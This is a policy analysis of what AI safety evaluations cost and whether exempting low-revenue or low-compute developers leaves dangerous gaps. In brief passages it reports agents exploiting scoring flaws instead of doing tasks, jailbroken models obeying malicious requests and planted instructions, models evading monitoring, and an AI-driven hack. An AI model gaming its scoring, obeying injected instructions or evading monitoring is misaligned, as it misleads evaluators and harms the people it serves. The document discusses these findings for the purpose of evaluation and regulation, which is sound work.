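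Tests can also become outdated quickly. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Since the two Astra models always succeed, the network can no longer show which of them is better at hacking. But it is still useful for testing weaker models. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the test could show whether a smaller developer's model had surpassed Sol. Smaller developers could therefore reuse tests that have become too easy for the leading companies' models.

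METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an agent fails half the time. This requires knowing how long each task takes a person. One of the researchers, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, in addition to rewards for task writers and the necessary software. METR can reuse these timings for every later model.

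Testing another model still takes staff time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a scaffold, adjusting it on a small set of tasks and then launching about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but software breaks and some tasks need repair. Staff also check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

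Longer tasks raise costs further because the agent may need to run experiments. In a newer METR test, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. METR counts the cost of experiments and human labour as well as running the agent. By that measure, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder. An equally efficient agent would need about $10,000 for a 4% gain, and the tester would have to pay that again for every repeat.

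### Red-teaming, audits and human trials

Expert red-teaming and outside audits have no standard price. Their cost depends mostly on how many people do the work, how long it takes, and what they are paid. Ten experts who each spend 80 hours trying to get weapons advice from a model would cost $120,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The cost would be about the same whether the model cost $1 million or $500 million to develop.

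Human trials test whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise. In one trial described by METR (2026), researchers randomly gave 153 novices either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for eight weeks of laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. The models gave novices only a modest advantage, although OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Relying on the cheap benchmark instead of the trial would have been misleading.

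Such a trial would cost about $1.2 million, assuming $1,000 per participant per week for pay, staff, materials and laboratory space. But GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, as the main barrier to running more trials, rather than cost. The author, who helped run the trial, also warned that long studies do not fit companies' release schedules, and proposed a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks are valid. Each trial would inform decisions about many models, so no single developer would have to pay for it.

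Researchers can run smaller trials on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people without a science background answer written questions and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience do longer tasks. Such trials avoid the cost of a laboratory, but they cannot show whether a novice can handle cells and equipment.

If developers choose tests by cost alone, they will mostly run benchmarks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers who rely on existing evidence neglect harms that are hard to measure. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce better evidence. An exemption based on cost can instead leave regulators without the evidence they would need to end it.

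### What would compliance cost?

Belfield argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what a developer spends on a frontier model. Belfield gave no figures, but reasoned that a company that could afford so much computing could also afford regulatory scrutiny, and that only a few companies would train such models, once or twice a year. This argument assumes that computing power continues to drive progress. Belfield acknowledged that the case for regulating by compute would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

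Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, are more worried about small companies, because regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately, particularly if it covers the many developers who modify other companies' models. This is compatible with Belfield's position, which concerned companies that train the largest models from scratch, while a downstream developer may spend very little.

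The debate over California's vetoed SB 1047 shows that cost can strongly influence a debate even without a detailed estimate. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) attribute the bill's defeat to concerns about innovation. In his veto message, however, Governor Newsom objected to the cost threshold rather than the price of testing.

A single cost estimate for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would be of limited use because neither law has a fixed list of tests. A developer that promised only a few automated tests might spend tens of thousands of dollars, while one that promised to run its own human trial could spend over a million. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have to evaluate the same model at several points, so they pay some of the costs more than once.

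### The same evaluation for three models

The cost of a plausible package shows how much a developer's size matters. The first two figures below come from published results, and the other three are assumptions about staff time and pay.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $36,000 | Average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| Twelve runs on an existing cyber range | $2,000 | Median run for GPT-6.2 Astra |
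| Staff to set up and check the tests | $30,000 | Three people for two weeks at $5,000 a week |
| Expert red-teaming | $120,000 | Ten experts for 80 hours at $150 an hour |
| Outside audit | $100,000 | Four auditors for five weeks at $5,000 a week |
| Total | $288,000 | |

The next table compares these costs with what the developer spent on the model before evaluating it. The last row adds a human trial, assumed to cost $1.2 million.

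| Evidence | Cost | $1 million model | $10 million model | $500 million model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and staff | $68,000 | 6.8% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Full package | $288,000 | 29% | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| Full package and own human trial | $1.5 million | 151% | 15% | 0.3% |

The assumptions have little effect on the results for the most expensive models. If all staff and expert costs doubled, the full package would cost $538,000, which is still only 0.1% of the cost of the $500 million model. For the $1 million model, the share would rise from 29% to 54%.

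Running the automated tests at four points in development, rather than once, would raise their cost from $68,000 to $272,000. Hugging Face cites the Pythia project, which released 2,464 saved versions of small models. It also cites other researchers' warning that evaluating so many versions could cost more than the main stage of training.

The fixed-cost premise of the REACH argument holds fairly well for people's time in AI evaluation, but less well for computing. An expert needs roughly as long to question a small model as a large one, so the cost per dollar of development is much higher for the small model. If the $1 million model were 100 times cheaper to run, the first two items would cost $380 instead of $38,000. The full package would still cost about $250,000, because most of it pays for people.

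A developer can also skip the expensive tests if a model does badly on the cheaper ones. If the $1 million model fails even easy hacking tasks, there is little reason to try it on Zero Energy. With the lower computing costs, the automated tests and staff would cost about $30,000, or 3% of the development cost. Like the cheap first check for chemicals, this approach works only if the first tests are good at detecting danger.

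For AI laws that use compute thresholds, it matters more which developers can afford the package. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training a model costs $10 million at the EU's threshold and $100 million at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The $1 million model falls below both. For a $100 million model, the full package would cost 0.3% of the training bill, or 1.5% with the developer's own human trial. The cost of testing is therefore a weak reason to exempt low-revenue developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations.

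That could change if computing became much cheaper. If the price fell to a tenth, training with 10²⁶ operations would cost $10 million and the full package would add 2.9%, which is noticeable but hardly enough to make a developer abandon the model. A chemical maker can be far worse off. The company in the earlier example that sells two tonnes a year at €2 a kilogram has yearly sales of €4,000, less than a third of the average registration cost in its band.

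### Who else could pay or test?

**Government institutes.** AISI can build tests that few small developers could afford, and it can draw on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, before its release. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST introduced a platform in July that grades models in selected areas using private data. Keeping the data private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

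Governments can also pay for research by others. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial of whether AI helps non-experts with laboratory biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, funded the trial, and OpenAI provided access to the models. Most small developers could not afford such trials.

Testing capacity is limited, however. AISI reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models later. METR, a non-government body that does similar work, says it cannot promise to cover every notable release. Its list of recent models it had not measured included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A team that needed two weeks per model and tested one at a time could test only 26 a year. A public institute with that capacity would probably test the best-known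 models first, so an obscure developer's model could wait a long time.

An institute also needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, especially with its safeguards off. The institute's results can inform a decision, but it cannot take over the developer's work, such as monitoring how people use the model or fixing weaknesses found in testing.

**Shared test suites.** AISI publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and has helped assemble a growing collection of compatible tests. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks for agents, runs on Inspect instead of new software. A small developer can also use Inspect, which saves most of the cost of building a test but not the cost of running it or checking the results.

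Developers could also share results. Hugging Face complains that companies, academics and auditors keep paying to run the same benchmarks on the same models, because most of these groups publish only a final score. The Every Eval Ever project stores detailed results in a common format so that others can reuse them. Sharing results, like sharing data under REACH, reduces duplicate testing but does not help a developer whose model nobody else has tested.

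Researchers are trying to make evaluation runs cheaper. For simple question-and-answer benchmarks, testing models on a small sample of the questions can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while barely changing the models' ranking. For agents, the known methods achieve only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's result partway through a task so the tester can stop the run early. These methods are better suited to ranking models than to safety decisions, because a regulator needs to know whether a model can carry out a particular attack, and the omitted task may be the one that would have shown it.

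The most sensitive tests are the hardest to share. If the tasks become public, later models may learn the answers during training, and questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. METR will test an open-weight model only through a hosting company that keeps no record of its private tasks. A small developer may therefore need a trusted organisation to run these tests, so testing would again depend on that organisation's capacity.

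Lawmakers could fund the testing of smaller companies' models by charging large developers. New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act both include a charge on large developers, though for other purposes. Testing 20 smaller companies' models a year with the $288,000 package would cost about $5.8 million. That is about 0.1% of the combined revenue of ten large developers, even if each had revenue of only $500 million.

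A levy would also let a regulator collect the money and choose the evaluators, so a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies already have too much influence on research into their own products, through funding and employment. A levy does not create more evaluators, though. If the shortage of skilled staff that GovAI describes also applies to other kinds of testing, much of the money would at first go to higher pay for the same people.

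As REACH does for chemicals, the EU's code of practice lets some developers rely on results for a similar model. This can save the whole cost of a test, but only if the two models are similar in the ability being tested. In the Zero Energy results, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, whereas its successor GPT-6 Astra always did, so anyone relying on the older model's result would have missed the change. Using GPT-6 Astra's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, however, would have given the right answer.

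A finding that a model is dangerous therefore carries over fairly safely to a more capable version, and a finding that it is harmless carries over to a weaker one. To rely on a finding of harmlessness, a small developer would have to show that its model is weaker than the tested one in the relevant area. A general benchmark may not show this, since a model can be mediocre overall but very good at biology.

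Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose requiring large developers to release an "analog", a small model trained on the same data as the large one and then taught to imitate it. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the large model. In one experiment, a method that suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters also worked on models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

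Those models are tiny compared with the ones the laws cover, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models. The proposal also concerns safeguards more than capabilities. The analog is meant to be less capable than the original, so if it failed to hack a network, that would not show that the original would fail too.

Williams and colleagues explain that a large company's evaluation of a model may no longer apply once a small company modifies the model, although this is where reuse looks most attractive. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, can add abilities or weaken the safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. The small company may know too little about the original model to judge the effect, and the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues recommend requiring the original developer to reduce these risks first, then adding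 targeted duties for companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such a company might test only for new dangerous abilities, which would cost less than a full evaluation if the original developer shared its tests and results.

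## Do lighter duties for smaller AI developers leave dangerous gaps?

Lighter duties do leave dangerous gaps, most clearly in California and New York, where a developer with a powerful model and little revenue does not have to test it for dangerous abilities or publish the results. The compute thresholds also create gaps, because they now miss some very capable models, including some from one of the largest developers. Specialised biological models usually fall below the thresholds or outside the laws. The EU gives small firms some relief but still requires them to evaluate their models, so the gaps there come mainly from its compute threshold.

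### Capable models need less compute each year

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* puts the yearly drop at about threefold, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold.

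If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a level of performance that takes C₀ operations today will take

C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. At g = 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in 2.1 years. At g = 4, it takes 1.7 years. At the earlier illustrative price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the training bill would fall from $100 million to $10 million even if computing itself got no cheaper. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets more capable models through every year.

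Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic improvements than these averages suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little at small scale, or even make things worse. In one made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This is reassuring about a university group working at 10²⁰, but less so about a start-up just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

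The thresholds may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a forum discussion (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). One participant pointed out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

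California's threshold is also 10²⁶, and lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic earns far more than $500 million a year, but California would not require a model report for most of its 2026 releases. Anthropic publishes safety assessments anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model without one. Removing the revenue exemption would not close this gap, because models below the compute threshold would still be excluded.

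### Open-weight models below the EU threshold

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data include these models:

| Model | Released | Open weights | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
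| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

All three open-weight models are below the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scored 26 points higher. For comparison, eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

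Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Algorithmic progress of three- or fourfold a year would explain less than a twofold saving in compute over that time. Moonshot may have trained its model partly on the output of stronger ones, or the benchmarks may overstate its ability. The compute figure for GPT-5 may also be too high. Epoch AI labels it speculative, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. The comparison is rough, but even if it is far off, Kimi K2.5 would still be far more capable than the models that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold.

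A developer can also deliberately reduce training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several ways to do so, including distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a finished one. They recommend that regulators assume distillation and similar forms of reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations might then match an ordinary one trained with 10²⁶.

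Another way is to have the trained model do more computing on each task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount usually makes up for about 100 times less training. If an ordinary attempt costs $1, the longer one would cost $100 to $1,000. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a criminal who needs only one working cyberattack might pay it.

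Other simple measures have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic would rather assess finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new AI. Regulators could assess small developers' models this way only if someone ran the tests those developers are now exempt from.

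### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can be useful in medicine, and potentially dangerous, with much less compute than a general-purpose model uses.

Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with Nvidia and several universities in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

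6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse.

Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The experiment shows that a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations can help design a working virus. It does not show that a novice could use such a model to make a human pathogen, because these viruses are harmless to people and the work took considerable expertise.

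President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Evo 2 would have been well above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California and New York did not adopt a separate threshold for biological models. Their laws cover only general-purpose models, so they might not apply to a specialised biological model even if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

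### Why revenue says less about exposure than tonnage does

A chemical maker has to produce every kilogram it sells, so tonnage limits how much of its product can reach people, though the share that does varies greatly. If regulators find a hazard and ban the substance, supply stops and exposure falls as people use up their stocks, unless the substance persists in the environment.

An AI developer makes an open-weight model once, and others can then copy it at almost no cost. The developer cannot recall the copies, so in the earlier decision model, a test after release averts a much smaller share of the harm than a test before release.

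Other companies can also earn money from a developer's model. Epoch AI ran some of its tests of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and some of its tests of GLM-4.7 through Together, two American companies that host other developers' models. A customer who pays Fireworks to use Kimi adds to Fireworks' revenue but may add nothing to the revenue of Moonshot, Kimi's developer. California's and New York's revenue thresholds count only the income of the developer and its affiliates.

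For a closed model sold at the going rate, revenue is a more reasonable guide. A developer that earns $5 million a year from $20 monthly subscriptions has about 21,000 subscribers. Another developer could earn the same $5 million from consulting and give its model to a million people. If each user has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe with the model, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

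1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in ten million, this is about 0.2% for the subscription model and 9.5% for the free one. The real difference could be larger, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards, while a company that keeps its model closed can ban users who misuse it.

### What independent tests have found

Emberson and Edwards report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Many open-weight developers earn much less than OpenAI or Anthropic, though not all are small.

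The gap between open and closed models is larger in hacking. Lee and Barry, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, built a separate index for cyber abilities. In October 2026 the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is a substantial lead for the large developers, but it also means that anyone can download a model with hacking abilities that only the leading companies had in the spring.

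Developers' own results tend to look better. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these counts may overstate how close the model came to the US frontier. They also mostly measure usefulness, which companies like to advertise, and give little evidence of how easily someone could misuse the model.

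Government testers have looked at misuse more directly. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

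These tests are more than a year old, and CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to prevail, but the difference is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. A model can be less capable than frontier models and still be easier to misuse, so an exemption based on the assumption that lower capability means lower risk can miss that risk.

Few of these developers had published tests of their own. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities. The other four were Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so a small budget cannot be the only reason for not reporting such testing. Seven companies are too few to estimate how many small developers report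 it.

The lack of published results weakens one of SB 53's main purposes. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can make better decisions later. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as an important early decision. Exempting low-revenue developers removes evidence about the companies that outsiders know least about, and lawmakers may then wrongly conclude that those companies pose no danger.

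### Do the largest developers give enough warning?

There is a good argument for concentrating on the largest companies. Since 2023, every model that has led Epoch AI's general index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. OpenAI's models were the first to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. If new dangers usually appear at a few rich companies, everyone else can learn what to expect from those companies' tests.

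A regulator could use this lead to decide which smaller developers' models to test first. Once a large developer's model passed a dangerous-capability threshold, the regulator could start with the smaller developers' models that were approaching the same general score. Open-weight models have lagged further behind in hacking than in general ability, so a general score would tend to prompt a cyber test too early, which is safer than too late. This method would work badly for a biological model, which may score nothing on a general index.

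But four to seven months is not long when AISI and its partner needed five months to build Zero Energy and California reviews its definitions once a year. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust those definitions by regulation. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations to the legislature, so a change now requires a new law.

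The California Department of Technology says the review must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third poorly if outsiders' estimates were usually wrong even for a developer as prominent as Anthropic. A private company's revenue is no easier to verify, and a young company may not know before training how much it will earn. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number.

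A more basic limitation of early warning is that a large developer's test can show that models of a certain strength are able to find software flaws, but not whether a particular start-up has working safeguards or is about to release its weights. The most alarming results in CAISI's tests concerned DeepSeek's safeguards, and testing at OpenAI would not have revealed them.

Heavier duties also don't guarantee that regulators learn about problems at the largest companies. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI, even though OpenAI is well above the revenue threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. An opponent of wider coverage could reasonably ask lawmakers to fix the law for large companies before extending it to small ones. Lawmakers could do both,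 though, and a better incident-reporting rule would be useful whoever had to follow it. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so lawmakers may soon have to decide again which developers to cover.

### Would wider duties drive out small developers?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has argued against a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. In October 2026 he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the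 compute of leading models and could favour rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks has a point about growth. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and Soder and Prović reported about 33 in July 2025. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary start-ups will pass that threshold, some with models years behind the frontier.

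The comparison with leading models is less convincing. Four days after Sacks's November remarks, Kaplan's data showed that several of the best models of 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The largest models may well have used 10²⁷, but a threshold near that level would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year. Raising the threshold to spare start-ups with weak models would also exempt companies with strong ones.

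The size of the burden would depend on the duty. Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which require developers to document and report what they do, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. If a compute threshold covers some harmless models, their developers do some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider a practically negligible burden.

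Casper and colleagues' claim that the burden is light is fair for registering a model, but less so for evaluating one. They support it by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do risk assessments. A ten-person company has made no such promise and employs nobody to do the assessments. The full package in the earlier cost example comes to about 3% of a $10 million training bill, or 15% with a human trial. An extra 3% would rarely put a company out of business, but 15% might change its plans. For a university laboratory with a $100,000 model, even the automated tests and staff would cost more than two-thirds of the training budget. Academic work at that scale needs an exemption, which a capability or compute threshold can provide without considering revenue.

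Wider duties could also take up scarce evaluators' time. In the earlier example, the package takes 46 weeks of work: six for staff to run and check the automated tests, 20 for red-teamers and 20 for auditors. Running it on 100 small developers' models would take 4,600 weeks, some of which evaluators would otherwise spend on more dangerous models. Running only the automated tests on all 100, then the rest of the package on the ten most worrying, would take 1,000 weeks. Even an imperfect screen of this kind would probably be a better way to allocate evaluators' time than revenue, which has no clear connection with what a model can do.

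Defenders of lighter duties can also point out that the EU's relief removes only paperwork, though California's and New York's remove more than that. But less paperwork can mean less evidence, even where testing continues. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. A small developer that tests its model but never has to report the results has the same reason to keep quiet about any dangers it finds.

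### Five kinds of developer

The arguments on both sides apply to some developers much better than to others.

| Developer | Duties in the EU | Duties in California and New York | Dangerous gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with a weak model | At most basic documentation | Usually none | No |
| Small firm with a near-frontier model | Full evaluation above 10²⁵ operations | At most a basic report and incident reports | Yes in the US, and below 10²⁵ in the EU |
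| Well-funded firm without revenue | Full evaluation above 10²⁵ operations | At most a basic report and incident reports | Yes in the US |
| Modifier of an open-weight model | Usually no evaluation | Usually none | Sometimes |
| Maker of a specialised biological model | Usually no evaluation | None | Yes for the most capable models |

The exemption is right for a small firm with a weak model, which is the case lawmakers usually have in mind. A full evaluation would cost more than the harm it could prevent, because people can already download stronger models. Somebody still has to establish that the model is weak, but this costs little because developers like to publish benchmark scores, and a group such as Epoch AI can test any model it can download.

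A small firm with a near-frontier model is the opposite case. It may have millions of users and poor safeguards, and nobody else has tested the same weights. In the US, the firm escapes the main duties if the model's training compute is below 10²⁶ operations or the firm's revenue is $500 million or less. The EU covers more of these firms but by default would miss a model like Kimi K2.5. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the European Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute. To do so in time, the Commission has to find out about the model early, ideally before anyone can download it.

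A well-funded firm without revenue has the weakest claim to relief because it can pay for the tests. Having few customers lowers the risk for now, but a firm that has spent hundreds of millions on training presumably plans to release something eventually. The American state laws would let it do so without publishing any dangerous-capability results. This gap would be the cheapest of the five to close.

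Modifiers of open-weight models are harder to regulate. They range from individuals to large corporations, and Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Modifiers seldom use enough compute to meet a threshold themselves. In three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos examined, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original training compute. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few modifiers to have duties as providers.

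It is sensible to exempt most companies that modify existing AI models from testing them. Thousands of companies adapt models to answer customers' questions or summarise documents, and testing each version would reveal almost nothing. A criminal who strips out a model's safeguards would ignore the duty anyway. The original developer can better check for this danger before release, by removing the safeguards itself and seeing what the model will do. If the original developer is exempt from testing, nobody has to check at either stage. A gap also remains when a company adds a serious new ability to a model, for instance by training a general model on specialised biological data. The targeted duties that Williams and colleagues propose could require such a company to test for new risks and report them, and governments could start with voluntary guidance for everyone else.

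Relief for small firms does little to explain the gap for specialised biological models, because a large drug company that trained one would owe no more evaluation than a university would. Most of these models predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation and pose little danger, so a duty on all of them would burden much useful research. The worrying ones are the few that can help design viruses or toxins. A law could identify them by their training data and purpose before anyone runs a test, much as EPA identifies PFAS by their chemical structure. Like EPA's rule, this approach would miss any danger that nobody had thought to list.
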